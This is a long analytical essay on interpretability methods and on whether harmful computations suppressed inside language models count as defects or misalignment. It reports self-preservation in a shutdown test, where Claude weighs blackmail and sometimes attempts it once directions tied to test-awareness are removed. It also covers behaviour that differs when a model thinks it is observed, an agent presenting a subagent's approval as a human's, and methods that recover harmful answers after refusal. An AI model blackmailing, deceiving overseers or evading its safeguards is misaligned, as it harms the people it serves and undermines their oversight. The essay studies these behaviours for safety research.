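- p₁ be the chance after researchers remove the suppressor;
- p₂ be the chance after they remove both the suppressor and the suspected harmful state.

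The test requires p₁ > p₀ and p₂ < p₁. Suppose the assistant writes the deceptive email 2 per cent of the time when intact (p₀) and 60 per cent of the time without the suppressor (p₁). If removing the suspected state as well lowers the rate to 15 per cent (p₂), that state was contributing to the harmful answer. If the rate falls only to 58 per cent, the suppressor was real, but the suspected state contributed little to the answer it suppressed.

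As with any ablation, the experiment needs a random control, and the model may compute the harmful answer only after losing the suppressor. The suspected state may also be the model's general tendency to do what users ask, which would contribute just as much to a harmless email. Repeating the measurements on a request for an email reminding staff to change their passwords would show whether the state is specific to harm.

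*SafeDepth* provides a partial example. In six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping one layer after the point where harmful intent was readable in the activations turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one other combination, restoring a missing layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. These results meet the first condition, p₁ > p₀. But skipping a layer does not identify the state that pushes the model towards the harmful answer, so we do not know whether the second condition is met.

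A model can also recognise harm when it has hardly any refusal mechanism to hide that recognition behind. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model with light safety training. At its best, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with a perfect score, which is evidence that the model recognised the harm, yet it rarely refused harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened the model's refusal direction, the output stayed the same at low strengths and became incoherent at higher ones, but never became a refusal.

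### Early decoding in Llama 2

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to recover harmful answers from inside Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with 40 layers. The models in the study refused every request in a standard set of blatantly harmful ones, so the researchers had another language model rewrite the requests to make the harm less obvious, and kept 100 of the results for testing. Llama responded to 39 per cent of these without any intervention.

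Ghandeharioun and colleagues then tried early decoding. They took the activation at the end of the prompt from an earlier layer and passed it directly to the final layer. This produced the first token of a response, and the model generated the rest as usual. The response rate rose to 56 per cent. They concluded that safety training does not remove harmful capabilities uniformly, and that harmful information often remains in earlier layers even when later safeguards keep it out of the text.

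For the 56 per cent figure, the researchers decoded from layers after the thirteenth and counted a request as successful if any one of those layers produced a response. The best single layer, layer 25, reached 40 per cent, one percentage point above the baseline. The combined rate was higher because different layers succeeded on different requests.

The researchers interpret this pattern as evidence that the safeguards in each layer respond to particular kinds of attack. That may be right, but repeated attempts could produce a similar rise. Early decoding used every second layer, which allowed up to thirteen tries at each request, while the ordinary model had one. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary model the same number of tries, each starting with a different first token.

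The measure of success was also generous. An automatic judge counted any response that "either start[s] to answer the prompt, or indicate[s] willingness to answer", even if it contained no harmful information. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the automatic judge lowered the score to 0.378, so the judge agreed with the humans nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

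The baseline also needs some adjustment. Rewriting had made about 9 of the 100 requests harmless, and Llama responded to all of them, so they account for nearly a quarter of the 39 baseline responses. Early decoding raised the total from 39 to 56, a net gain of 17 out of the 61 requests that Llama had refused, or 28 per cent. It could have reversed somewhat more refusals than that if it also lost some of the original responses, but the totals do not by themselves support the paper's claim that early decoding can recover harmful information after a refusal "most of the time".

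The more basic problem is that only the first token came from the earlier layer. The model runs all its layers for every later token, so it can compute the harmful answer while writing the response. An odd first token can keep the model from opening with its usual apology, much like a jailbreak that forces the opening words of a response. The guide for human raters includes a response that began with the meaningless fragment "tery" and went on to outline a harmful plan, and another that began with "publicly" and then refused.

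The experiment is good evidence that Llama had stored knowledge it would not normally output and that its refusals depended partly on how the response began, but it is weak evidence that the skipped layers contained a candidate completion.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues changed how Llama represented the user by subtracting a direction associated with selfish users at a single layer. This raised the model's response rate to 53 per cent, while subtracting a refusal direction raised it only to 42 per cent. They then had the model describe its altered activations in words, and found that it attributed more innocent motives to the requests. The selfishness intervention therefore seems to have changed how well the model recognised harm. An intervention can make harmful answers more common by causing the model to represent a request as harmless, without releasing anything the model had been suppressing.

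### How the Jacobian lens works

Early decoding, like the logit lens, assumes that an activation from an earlier layer is already in a format the end of the model can use. *J-Space* gives an example where this is only partly true. Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, was given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it sensibly, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The logit lens mostly returned general continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24.

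The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens only in its table of averaged effects, J. Mathematicians call a table of rates of change a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the lens in July 2026, define J as

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

In this formula, h(t) is the activation at token position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average runs over texts and both positions.

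Gurnee and colleagues average tables over many texts because a table from one text reflects both a concept's general tendency to lead to a word and the concept's particular use in that text. Averaging is meant to keep the general tendency.

Averaging can hide a direction that raises a word's score in some texts and lowers it in others. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a small increase along direction A raises the final score for "fraud" by 3 units in one text, 2 in another and 4 in a third. The average is 3, so the lens will show A as favouring "fraud". The same increase along direction B raises the score by 5 in one text and lowers it by 5 in another. The average is zero, so the lens will miss B, even though its effect in each text is larger than any of A's.

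Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. For a direction v of length 1,

size of J·v = (consistency across texts) × (consistency across token positions) × (average size of the effect)

Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. In the example, ignoring differences between token positions, A has an average effect of 3 and a consistency of 1, so its score is 3. B has an average effect of 5 but a consistency of 0, so its score is 0. The lens therefore ranks concepts higher when their effect is steady wherever they appear. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction can score highly while accounting for almost any share of the activation's variation, so a high-ranking concept may make up little of the activation.

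*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, even with an average table, the direction for a word is the one in which a very small change raises the word's score fastest across the whole set of texts. But Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average table need not behave like the table for any individual text, and they found clear differences in four open models.

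Gurnee and colleagues use ordinary texts resembling those in pretraining, so the lens estimates what the activation would tend to make the model say in such texts. A refusal is an unusual context, where the same content may have the opposite effect. For example, a representation of "weapon" could make the word more likely in a news story but make an apology more likely in a conversation with a user who wants to build a weapon.

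### How reliable the readings are

To test the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as the spider in a question about legs. In all six sets, the Jacobian lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest in two sets and substantial in the other four. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a fairly small difference between the Jacobian and logit lenses in another language model, Minerva-7B. In the later-middle layers, the Jacobian lens identified words the study classed as suppressed for 25 prompts, and the logit lens for 21.

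Finding a concept in a model does not guarantee that the model is using it in the expected way. In another *J-Space* experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, and asked the model for related facts, such as the capital. The answer changed to match the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. These effects are large, but the replacement still failed in almost half the trials at the higher strength.

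How well lens readings predict a model's output can also depend on which words researchers count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readings to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. A readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median score of 0.531 over four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. A readout with an extended word list scored 0.717. A researcher who used only the original list could have concluded that the activations contained almost nothing relevant.

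Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write a public review of the lens paper. The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate concepts in something like a working memory, and reproduced some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But the reviewer regarded the lens as an approximation that would miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The reviewer recommended using it to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but was less confident about using it to confirm them. The reviewer also noted that removing lens directions may only make the model less likely to say certain words, and that the absence of those words from the text could cause any later change in behaviour.

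An independent attempt to use the lens on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, failed. The test compared how well this lens and the logit lens recovered the model's own top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using five times as much text to calculate the averages didn't change the overall result.

The next-token test is only weak evidence that the lens fails at its main purpose, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token. They regard this as a sign that it finds something else. The GPT-2 experiment also tested predictions for the five tokens after that, where the lens should have had a better chance, and it did worse again. But neither measure checks whether the lens can find an unspoken intermediate concept. The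 lens may not work on every model, so anyone applying it to a small one should first test it on concepts whose presence they can verify.

### From a readable word to an imminent answer

If a lens reading from the password-email refusal includes "fraud", this doesn't establish that the concept of fraud is present in the model, and even if it is, the model may not have been about to say the word.

A word in a lens reading may be a fragment of a longer word, so it doesn't always show which concept is present. Barez and colleagues note that "photo" could stand for photoperiodism or several other words. In Anthropic's test of whether a model would blackmail an executive, the lens could show the relevant concept only as "black". Other words may appear because they are related to what the model has read. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words from a single category, such as animals,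 nearly the whole list appeared in the readings after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. Similarly, a request about deceptive emails might bring up "phishing" and "credentials" because they are related to the topic, even if the model has not worked out how to use them.

Even if a concept is present, the lens doesn't show its role. Gurnee and colleagues describe the reading as a bag of concepts. From a list with "staff", "password" and "steal", a reader can't tell who is stealing or whether the model treats the theft as acceptable. Yang and colleagues therefore needed a second model to assign roles.

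Two experiments give direct evidence that a concept can be present in a model without the model being about to say the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in several layers, but the model copied the sentence without mentioning fruit. In another experiment, they added the direction for "lightning" to the model's activations during a user's message. The model named lightning only when its response reached the question of whether it had detected an added thought.

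Forbidding a word can make it appear in the lens readings. When the researchers told models not to think about something, it appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling models that the subject was irrelevant made it appear less often, but did not remove it entirely. A refusal involves a forbidden subject almost by definition, so harmful words are likely to appear in the activations of a model that successfully keeps them out of its output.

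A harmful computation could lie behind a refusal even when the lens shows no sign of one. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. Claude gave one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens while it read the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions. Claude had used grammatical information in both cases, but the lens showed it only when Claude needed to name it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could likewise become automatic enough to bypass the lens.

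The word "fraud" appeared in two of their audits but referred to different things. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that the auditor had fabricated, and the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which described a trick that someone else was playing on the model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 got a subsidiary agent to approve an action and then presented the approval as if it had come from a human. As the model composed that message, the lens gave "fake" and "fraud", which described the model's own conduct. Those words could have been part of a plan to deceive or an assessment of what it was doing, since the lens can also show objections that a model never voices. In other cases, such as the Tylenol overdose, alarming words describe a danger to the user.

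Researchers can tell these roles apart only by changing the representation. If removing "fraud" from the activations makes the assistant more likely to write the password email, the concept helped it recognise the harm. If they first disable the refusal, and removing "fraud" then makes the email less likely or less deceptive, the concept helped produce it. The concept could do both, because an assistant needs some idea of fraud either to commit it or to refuse.

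## What would make an internal computation a defect

Researchers can agree on every measurement of a suppressed harmful computation and still disagree about whether it is a defect, because the word has more than one meaning. To a software engineer, a defect is something inside the system that causes trouble, while a court asks whether the product is as safe as the public can expect. A refusal can therefore involve a defect under one definition but not the other.

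### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have terms that distinguish problems inside a system from problems that reach its users. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or suspected cause of an error.

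Suppose a billing program contains a mistake in its rule for leap years. On most days this fault is dormant because nothing triggers it. On 29 February it becomes active and puts a wrong date in memory, which is an error. The program fails if that date appears on a customer's bill, but a later check can prevent the failure by correcting the date first. Engineers call the ability to avoid failures despite faults "fault tolerance".

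When the assistant refuses to write a password-stealing email, the weights that produce the email's opening seem to be the fault under this scheme, and the activations that represent the opening seem to be the error. The suppressor provides fault tolerance, and a failure occurs only if the email reaches the user. Avižienis and colleagues use "defect", "bug" and "flaw" as words for a kind of fault, so strictly speaking, the defect would be in the weights, and the harmful activations would be its effect.

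But this assumes that the harmful activations are an error. Avižienis and colleagues first describe an error as a deviation from the correct state of the service. They then extend this to any part of the total state that may lead to a failure, because many errors never reach the user. A suppressed harmful computation fits the wider description almost automatically, since by definition it would make harmful output more likely if nothing counteracted it. But the wider description covers too much if taken literally.

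Suppose a shop's program calculates the price of a jacket. It starts with £100, adds £20 for delivery to get £120, and subtracts a £30 voucher to get £90. If the subtraction stopped working, the customer would pay £120, so the £120 could lead to a failure. But the £120 is not an error, because the program should hold that number at that point. In another shop, a clerk types £120 for a jacket that costs £90, and an automatic check restores the right price before anyone sees it. Here the £120 is an error. Both programs hold 120 and then 90, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which one went wrong.

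The shops can settle this by checking what their programs are supposed to do, but no developer has written down what a language model's activations should be at layer 20 when a user asks for a deceptive email. If the middle layers are supposed to collect likely continuations for later layers to choose from, a harmful continuation is no more a defect than the price before the voucher. If they are supposed to hold only continuations the assistant may give, it is a defect, like the clerk's mistake.

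The answer also depends on how we divide up the model. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system. The first twenty layers have failed if we treat them as a component whose job is to propose acceptable answers, but nothing has failed if we treat the whole model as one component. Avižienis and colleagues also accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because a written specification may not capture what a system is for. Internal activations usually have no specification, which leaves even more room for dispute.

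### Near misses

Safety engineers also investigate near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an aircraft strays onto a runway and a controller orders another aircraft to abandon its landing. Nobody is hurt, but the airport investigates because the next pair of aircraft might collide. If the first aircraft had stopped at a red light before the runway, there would be nothing to investigate. A safeguard prevents a collision in both cases, but in the first case something had already gone wrong, which left little margin for another mistake.

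We can estimate the margin behind a refusal because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose one assistant writes the deceptive email in 2 per cent of attempts and another in one attempt in a million. A single refusal looks the same from either. Over 50 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one harmful email is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

for the less reliable assistant and about 0.005 per cent for the other. Each refusal by the less reliable assistant is a near miss, even if its activations contain no draft of the email. The other assistant might suppress a draft every time and still have a wide margin. So the presence of a harmful draft doesn't by itself make a refusal a near miss.

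Near misses are useful to study because a safeguard can deteriorate without changing the output. Avižienis and colleagues discuss masking, in which a system routinely compensates for errors, and warn that it can conceal "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". For example, if two mechanisms can each stop the deceptive email, later training might destroy one without changing any answer. The developer would discover the loss only when the other mechanism also failed. This could happen in a language model, because Prakash and colleagues found evidence of backup features for refusal.

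For this reason, engineers usually combine masking with error detection. A developer could similarly use a lens to estimate how likely the harmful opening became in the middle layers before the suppressor reduced it, and record the estimate. The record would be useful even to someone who thinks only outputs can be defective, because it might give warning of a future failure.

### What the parts are for

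Whether a part is defective depends on what it is for, and philosophers have studied this mainly in living things. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. It would therefore be malfunctioning if it thumped without moving blood, but not if it pumped silently.

A manufactured object's function usually comes from its designer's intention. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained the functions of organs by natural selection. In their account, a part's function is the effect that earlier versions were selected for. Hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring.

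Language models have functions of both kinds. Developers intend the model as a whole to be a helpful and safe assistant, but they don't design its individual representations. Training produces those by repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve a score. The selection account therefore fits the representations better. The fit is imperfect because natural selection acts on variation among many organisms, while training adjusts one set of weights.

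Pretraining text includes fraudulent emails, so a representation that helps the model continue one would have improved the model's score. When that representation becomes active because a user asks for a deceptive email, it is doing what pretraining selected it to do, so on this account it is not malfunctioning.

The suppressor exists because safety training rewarded refusals, so its function is to make harmful answers less likely. If a reworded request gets past it, the suppressor is the part that has failed. But one could argue that this failure doesn't make it defective. An eye isn't defective because it sees nothing in a dark room, and an unfamiliar attack likewise puts the suppressor outside the conditions it was selected for.

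Safety training might also give the harmful representation a new function. If training connects the representation to a general signal for harmful requests, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested, the representation may help the assistant refuse a phishing request. Removing it would then damage the safeguard.

The harmful representation may also remain because removing it would barely reduce the training penalty. When a model learns from examples of refusals, the usual penalty for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the first token of the refusal has a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Once the suppressor has raised the probability to 0.99, the penalty is 0.01, so removing the representation could reduce the penalty on that token by at most 0.01. The representation might then be vestigial, like the tiny wings of a kiwi. Its survival would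 not show that it had acquired a use during safety training, or that the assistant was still disposed to use it for harm.

A part can also work perfectly and still make a product defective. Suppose a company sells a video-only baby monitor that contains a working microphone, and its software discards the sound. A buyer could reasonably say that the microphone shouldn't be there. Someone could make the same complaint about an assistant that drafts phishing emails before refusing to send them. The complaint is about the design of the whole assistant, so whether it holds depends on the standard the assistant is supposed to meet.

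### Judging the answer alone

The simplest standard is to judge only what the system outputs. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 came close to this. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, according to the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that instead rewards the most helpful answer within the safety rules. In its reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a response and receives the reward

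r = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a working phishing email scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is zero. A refusal with advice on training staff to recognise such emails might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, not on the reasoning trace or activations. If one model drafts part of the phishing email in its reasoning trace and another does not, they receive the same reward for the same final answer. In an earlier stage of training, however, the model learns to reproduce examples that include both reasoning and an answer. OpenAI produces these by having another model consult the safety rules, then removes the examples with unsafe answers. So this stage influences the trace, even though the later reward does not grade it.

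Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe on plainly malicious ones. This is good evidence that training on outputs can improve them, but we can't infer from it whether either model had fewer harmful activations.

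OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should act, also focuses on behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it covers the intended behaviour and not every detail of how a model produces it. One stated purpose of the spec is to help people decide whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

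Judging a model by its outputs has advantages, because people are harmed by what a system writes or does, and anyone can check an answer without relying on a disputed lens reading. But a correct answer may be due to luck or to the wrong cause. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave badly in new situations.

### Judging the whole path to the answer

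A doctor who misreads a patient's chart and happens to prescribe the right drug has still made a mistake. We could likewise judge every step that leads to a model's answer, and count a harmful step as a defect even if the answer is safe.

Some distinctions in the developers' rules are hard to apply without looking at the model's internal computation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. An assistant that deletes a user's files might have pursued the wrong objective or made a mistake while pursuing the right one, and the deletion alone doesn't show which. The October 2026 edition replaced both categories with one for failures that originate with the model. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would have kept them separate.

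The new edition also requires models to make their actions legible and to flag evidence of misalignment. These rules go beyond grading answers, because they require information that would help people oversee the model. They still apply to what the model does and reports, and do not prohibit particular activations.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which places more emphasis on character and virtue. An emphasis on character gives a stronger reason to examine the computation behind an answer, because two people can act alike from different motives. But not every harmful thought is a flaw of character. An honest person can think of a lie and decide not to tell it, and a fraud investigator has to think through how a fraud would work.

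Anyone who judges the whole path therefore has to say which steps are unacceptable. Of the five kinds of hidden content, it makes little sense to prohibit harm recognition or stored knowledge, since a safe assistant needs both. Prohibiting readable harmful words would have the same problem. A rule against candidate completions or plans is easier to defend, but those are harder to detect in activations. Such a rule would be easier to enforce in reasoning traces, where researchers can count how often a harmful draft appears.

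### Judging what the system would do under other conditions

A third standard counts an internal computation as a defect if it would contribute to harmful output under other conditions, even if the current answer is safe. This resembles what engineers call a dormant fault. Avižienis and colleagues also call an internal fault a "vulnerability" if it allows something external, such as an attack, to harm the system.

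Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 two questions that requested the same information about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the more technical-sounding version in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one. Someone who saw only the refusal would have found nothing wrong, although the model was already disposed to give the information to a user who worded the question differently.

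A reasonable test for defects includes only conditions that the system can be expected to face. Arditi and colleagues made thirteen models answer harmful requests by removing a direction from their activations, so a test that allowed any change would count all thirteen as defective. A car will also crash if someone cuts its brake lines, but that doesn't make the brakes defective. If a company runs a model on its own computers, the expected conditions include reworded requests and jailbreaks. If it releases the weights, they also include retraining and ablation, because anyone who downloads the model can attempt them. The same computation could therefore be a defect in a downloadable model but not in one that users can reach only through a company's service.

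OpenAI's most recent rules give some support to this standard. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, states that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. A model that refuses a request only when the wording is familiar falls short of that aim. The practical difference between this standard and judging outputs shrinks as a model gains users, because when millions of people ask questions, many of the conditions a tester could imagine will eventually occur.

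### How European law defines a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and technical features, its reasonably foreseeable use and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements.

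A model's internal computation could count as a technical feature, but a court would consider its effect on safety. The directive's recitals, in the Council of the European Union's text, support this reading. They refer to the safety that the public at large can expect, including under some foreseeable misuse. People can expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and the company's liability does not shrink because someone else exploited it. The legal test is therefore closest to judging a system by what it would do under other foreseeable conditions.

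A person can claim compensation only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A harmful computation that never affects the output therefore gives nobody a claim. It could still become evidence after some other output caused damage, since a court can order a company to disclose relevant material. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The recitals list the need to explain an AI system's inner workings among the difficulties of proving what caused the damage, but that passage does not require the inner workings themselves to be safe.

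A company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may become harder to use as probes, lenses and other methods for reading activations improve. But a product is not defective merely because a better one appears later, so a future model without suppressed harmful computations would not by itself make current models defective.

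The directive also treats someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, as the manufacturer of the modified version. This could apply to a person who removes a model's refusal direction and sells the result. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Applying the standards to four cases

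In each of these invented cases, a user asks for the password-stealing email and the assistant refuses. The last column covers rewordings and attacks that the developer could reasonably expect.

| What happens inside the assistant, and what it does if the request changes | Answer alone | Whole path | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm without drafting an email, and keeps refusing | No defect | No defect | No defect |
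| It drafts the email's opening but suppresses it, and keeps refusing | No defect | Defect, if an assistant should not draft such an email | No defect |
| It drafts the opening and suppresses it, but writes the email when the user rewords the request | No defect | Defect, if an assistant should not draft such an email | Defect |
| It recognises the harm without drafting an email, but misses the harm in a reworded request and writes the email | No defect | No defect | Defect |

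The assistant that misses the harm in a reworded request is defective by the last standard because its harm recognition is too narrow, not because of a suppressed harmful computation. Showing that a system is defective therefore doesn't show that a particular computation is the defect.

When the assistant suppresses a draft but later writes the email in response to a reworded request, the draft might have contributed to the failure, or the suppressor might be the only part at fault. Researchers could test this by removing the draft's representation, as in the counterfactual test for suppression, and checking whether the reworded request produces the email less often. Even if removing the draft helps, a better suppressor might also have prevented the failure.

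The hardest case is an assistant that drafts the opening of a harmful email internally, suppresses it and keeps refusing under every condition it can be expected to meet. One argument that it is defective is that the tests missed a realistic condition in which it would not refuse. More testing could confirm this or make it less likely. The other argument is that an assistant should not draft such an email even if it never sends it. Testing cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how an assistant ought to work.

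## The argument that suppressed harm shows misalignment

One reason to object to an assistant that drafts harmful emails, even if it never sends them, is that the drafts may reveal what it is inclined to do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model internally considers a harmful option.
2. Considering the option reflects a disposition to take it.
3. Something other than the model's values holds it back.
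4. The model is therefore misaligned, although its output is safe.

"Values" can mean stable tendencies to reject an option because of the harm it would do, whether or not the model feels anything. Suppose two people think about stealing from a shop but leave without doing so. The first wanted to steal a watch but noticed the cameras. All three premises are true of that person, and the shopkeeper should be worried. The second thought about theft only because a sign warned of shoplifters, so only the first premise is true of that person, and the shopkeeper has no reason to worry.

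### The blackmail test

The most detailed evidence comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day, which gives the assistant both the means and a motive for blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at chosen points while Claude read the emails. The lens lists the words an activation tends to make a model output.

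As Claude read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "compromise", "scandal" and "black", the start of "blackmail". When Claude reached the announcement of the shutdown, the lens showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". At the last position before Claude's response, it showed words including "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The researchers concluded that Claude was considering coercion before it wrote anything.

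A more elaborate method, the oracle lens, trains a second model to describe an activation in short phrases rather than single words. For Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the same emails, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown, it produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Text sampled from Haiku at that point continued with "2 hours ago", so the phrase wasn't simply a prediction of the next words. On average, the phrases accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in activations, and they describe Haiku rather than Sonnet.

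These readings make the first premise plausible but offer less support for the second, because anyone who understood the emails would notice the opportunity for blackmail. A security officer reading them would think of "leverage" too. To find out whether Claude was disposed to use that leverage, the researchers had to change something and see how Claude responded.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

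The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, and Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues compiled 28 words and word fragments that suggested an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the directions for these words from Claude's middle and later layers at every token position, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

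| | Unaltered Claude | Claude with test-awareness directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it said the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If the ablation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the altered runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. But all the runs come from six versions of one story, so the 7 per cent rate can't be used to estimate how often Claude would attempt blackmail in other situations. Although the unaltered model made no attempts in 180 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent.

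In the large majority of altered runs, Claude still declined and gave ethical reasons, such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that awareness of the test was one cause of Claude's good behaviour but not the only one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but in most of these runs Claude behaved well without any apparent belief that it was being tested.

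The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument requires. When Claude takes this situation to be real, it seems to have some disposition to attempt blackmail, but something that looks like an ethical objection usually overrides it. A 7 per cent blackmail rate would still be alarming in an assistant with access to a company's email.

The experiment also leaves a gap between the first premise and the second. In the terms of the counterfactual test for suppression, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 7 per cent. The researchers did not measure p₂, the rate of blackmail after also removing "leverage", "threat" and similar words. Without it, we don't know whether the words the lens found contributed to the 13 attempts.

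### What else the ablation could have changed

Gurnee and colleagues report no control for this ablation, such as removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength, though they used such controls elsewhere in the paper. Some of the blackmail could therefore be the result of general disruption. *PRISM* shows how misleading an uncontrolled intervention can be. It steered models along a direction that was supposed to represent faked compliance, then along one learned only from refusals, which involve no compliance to fake. The second direction changed compliance at least as much as the first.

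"Fake", "sham" and "fals", which were among the 28, also relate to dishonesty, so removing them might weaken Claude's recognition that blackmail is wrong as well as its suspicion of a test. Even a random control would not rule this out. A better comparison would remove only words that seldom describe wrongdoing, such as "benchmark" and "simulation".

The outside reviewer worries that removing lens directions may work only by keeping certain words out of the text. This worry also applies to the blackmail result, which *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls confounded. If Claude writes that it is in a test, it reads those words as it continues, and they may make it behave better.

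The reviewer still expected some genuine effect, because unaltered Claude didn't attempt blackmail even in the 29 per cent of 180 runs (about 52) in which it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the words were enough to produce a 7 per cent rate of blackmail, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2 per cent. The missing words are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though those runs may have differed in other ways.

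Anthropic had found a similar pattern with another method before it released the model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, researchers suppressed internal features related to artificial or test-like situations. Claude mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Because the two methods agree, the blackmail result is less likely to be due only to the choice of words.

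Researchers could also make the story more realistic instead of altering the activations. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote eleven sets of test prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 to resemble ordinary use. A lens-based measure of test-awareness fell in every set, and eight of the reductions were statistically significant. If blackmail also became more common as the scenario became more convincing, damage from an ablation could not explain the increase.

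### Fear of a grade and disbelief in the story

If the ablation did exactly what the researchers intended, whether the third premise is true depends on why suspecting that it was being tested had kept Claude from blackmail.

Claude may have expected someone to grade its behaviour. In that case it resembles the shopper who noticed the cameras, and the third premise is true. But Claude may have thought the shutdown would not happen. An actor who turns down a bribe on stage isn't resisting temptation, because there is no money. If Claude saw the emails as fiction, it had nothing to gain from blackmail, and no harmful inclination needed suppressing.

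The altered runs fit the second explanation fairly well, since Claude treated the shutdown as a real threat to its existence and, in a minority of them, concluded that blackmail was its only viable option. But the unaltered runs are also consistent with concern about a grade, because Claude's reasoning typically opened by calling the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics". The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Claude feared a grade, blackmail should become more common when Claude is told that the emails are real but nobody will review its actions. If Claude disbelieved the story, blackmail should become more common when the emails are convincing, even if Claude knows that someone is watching.

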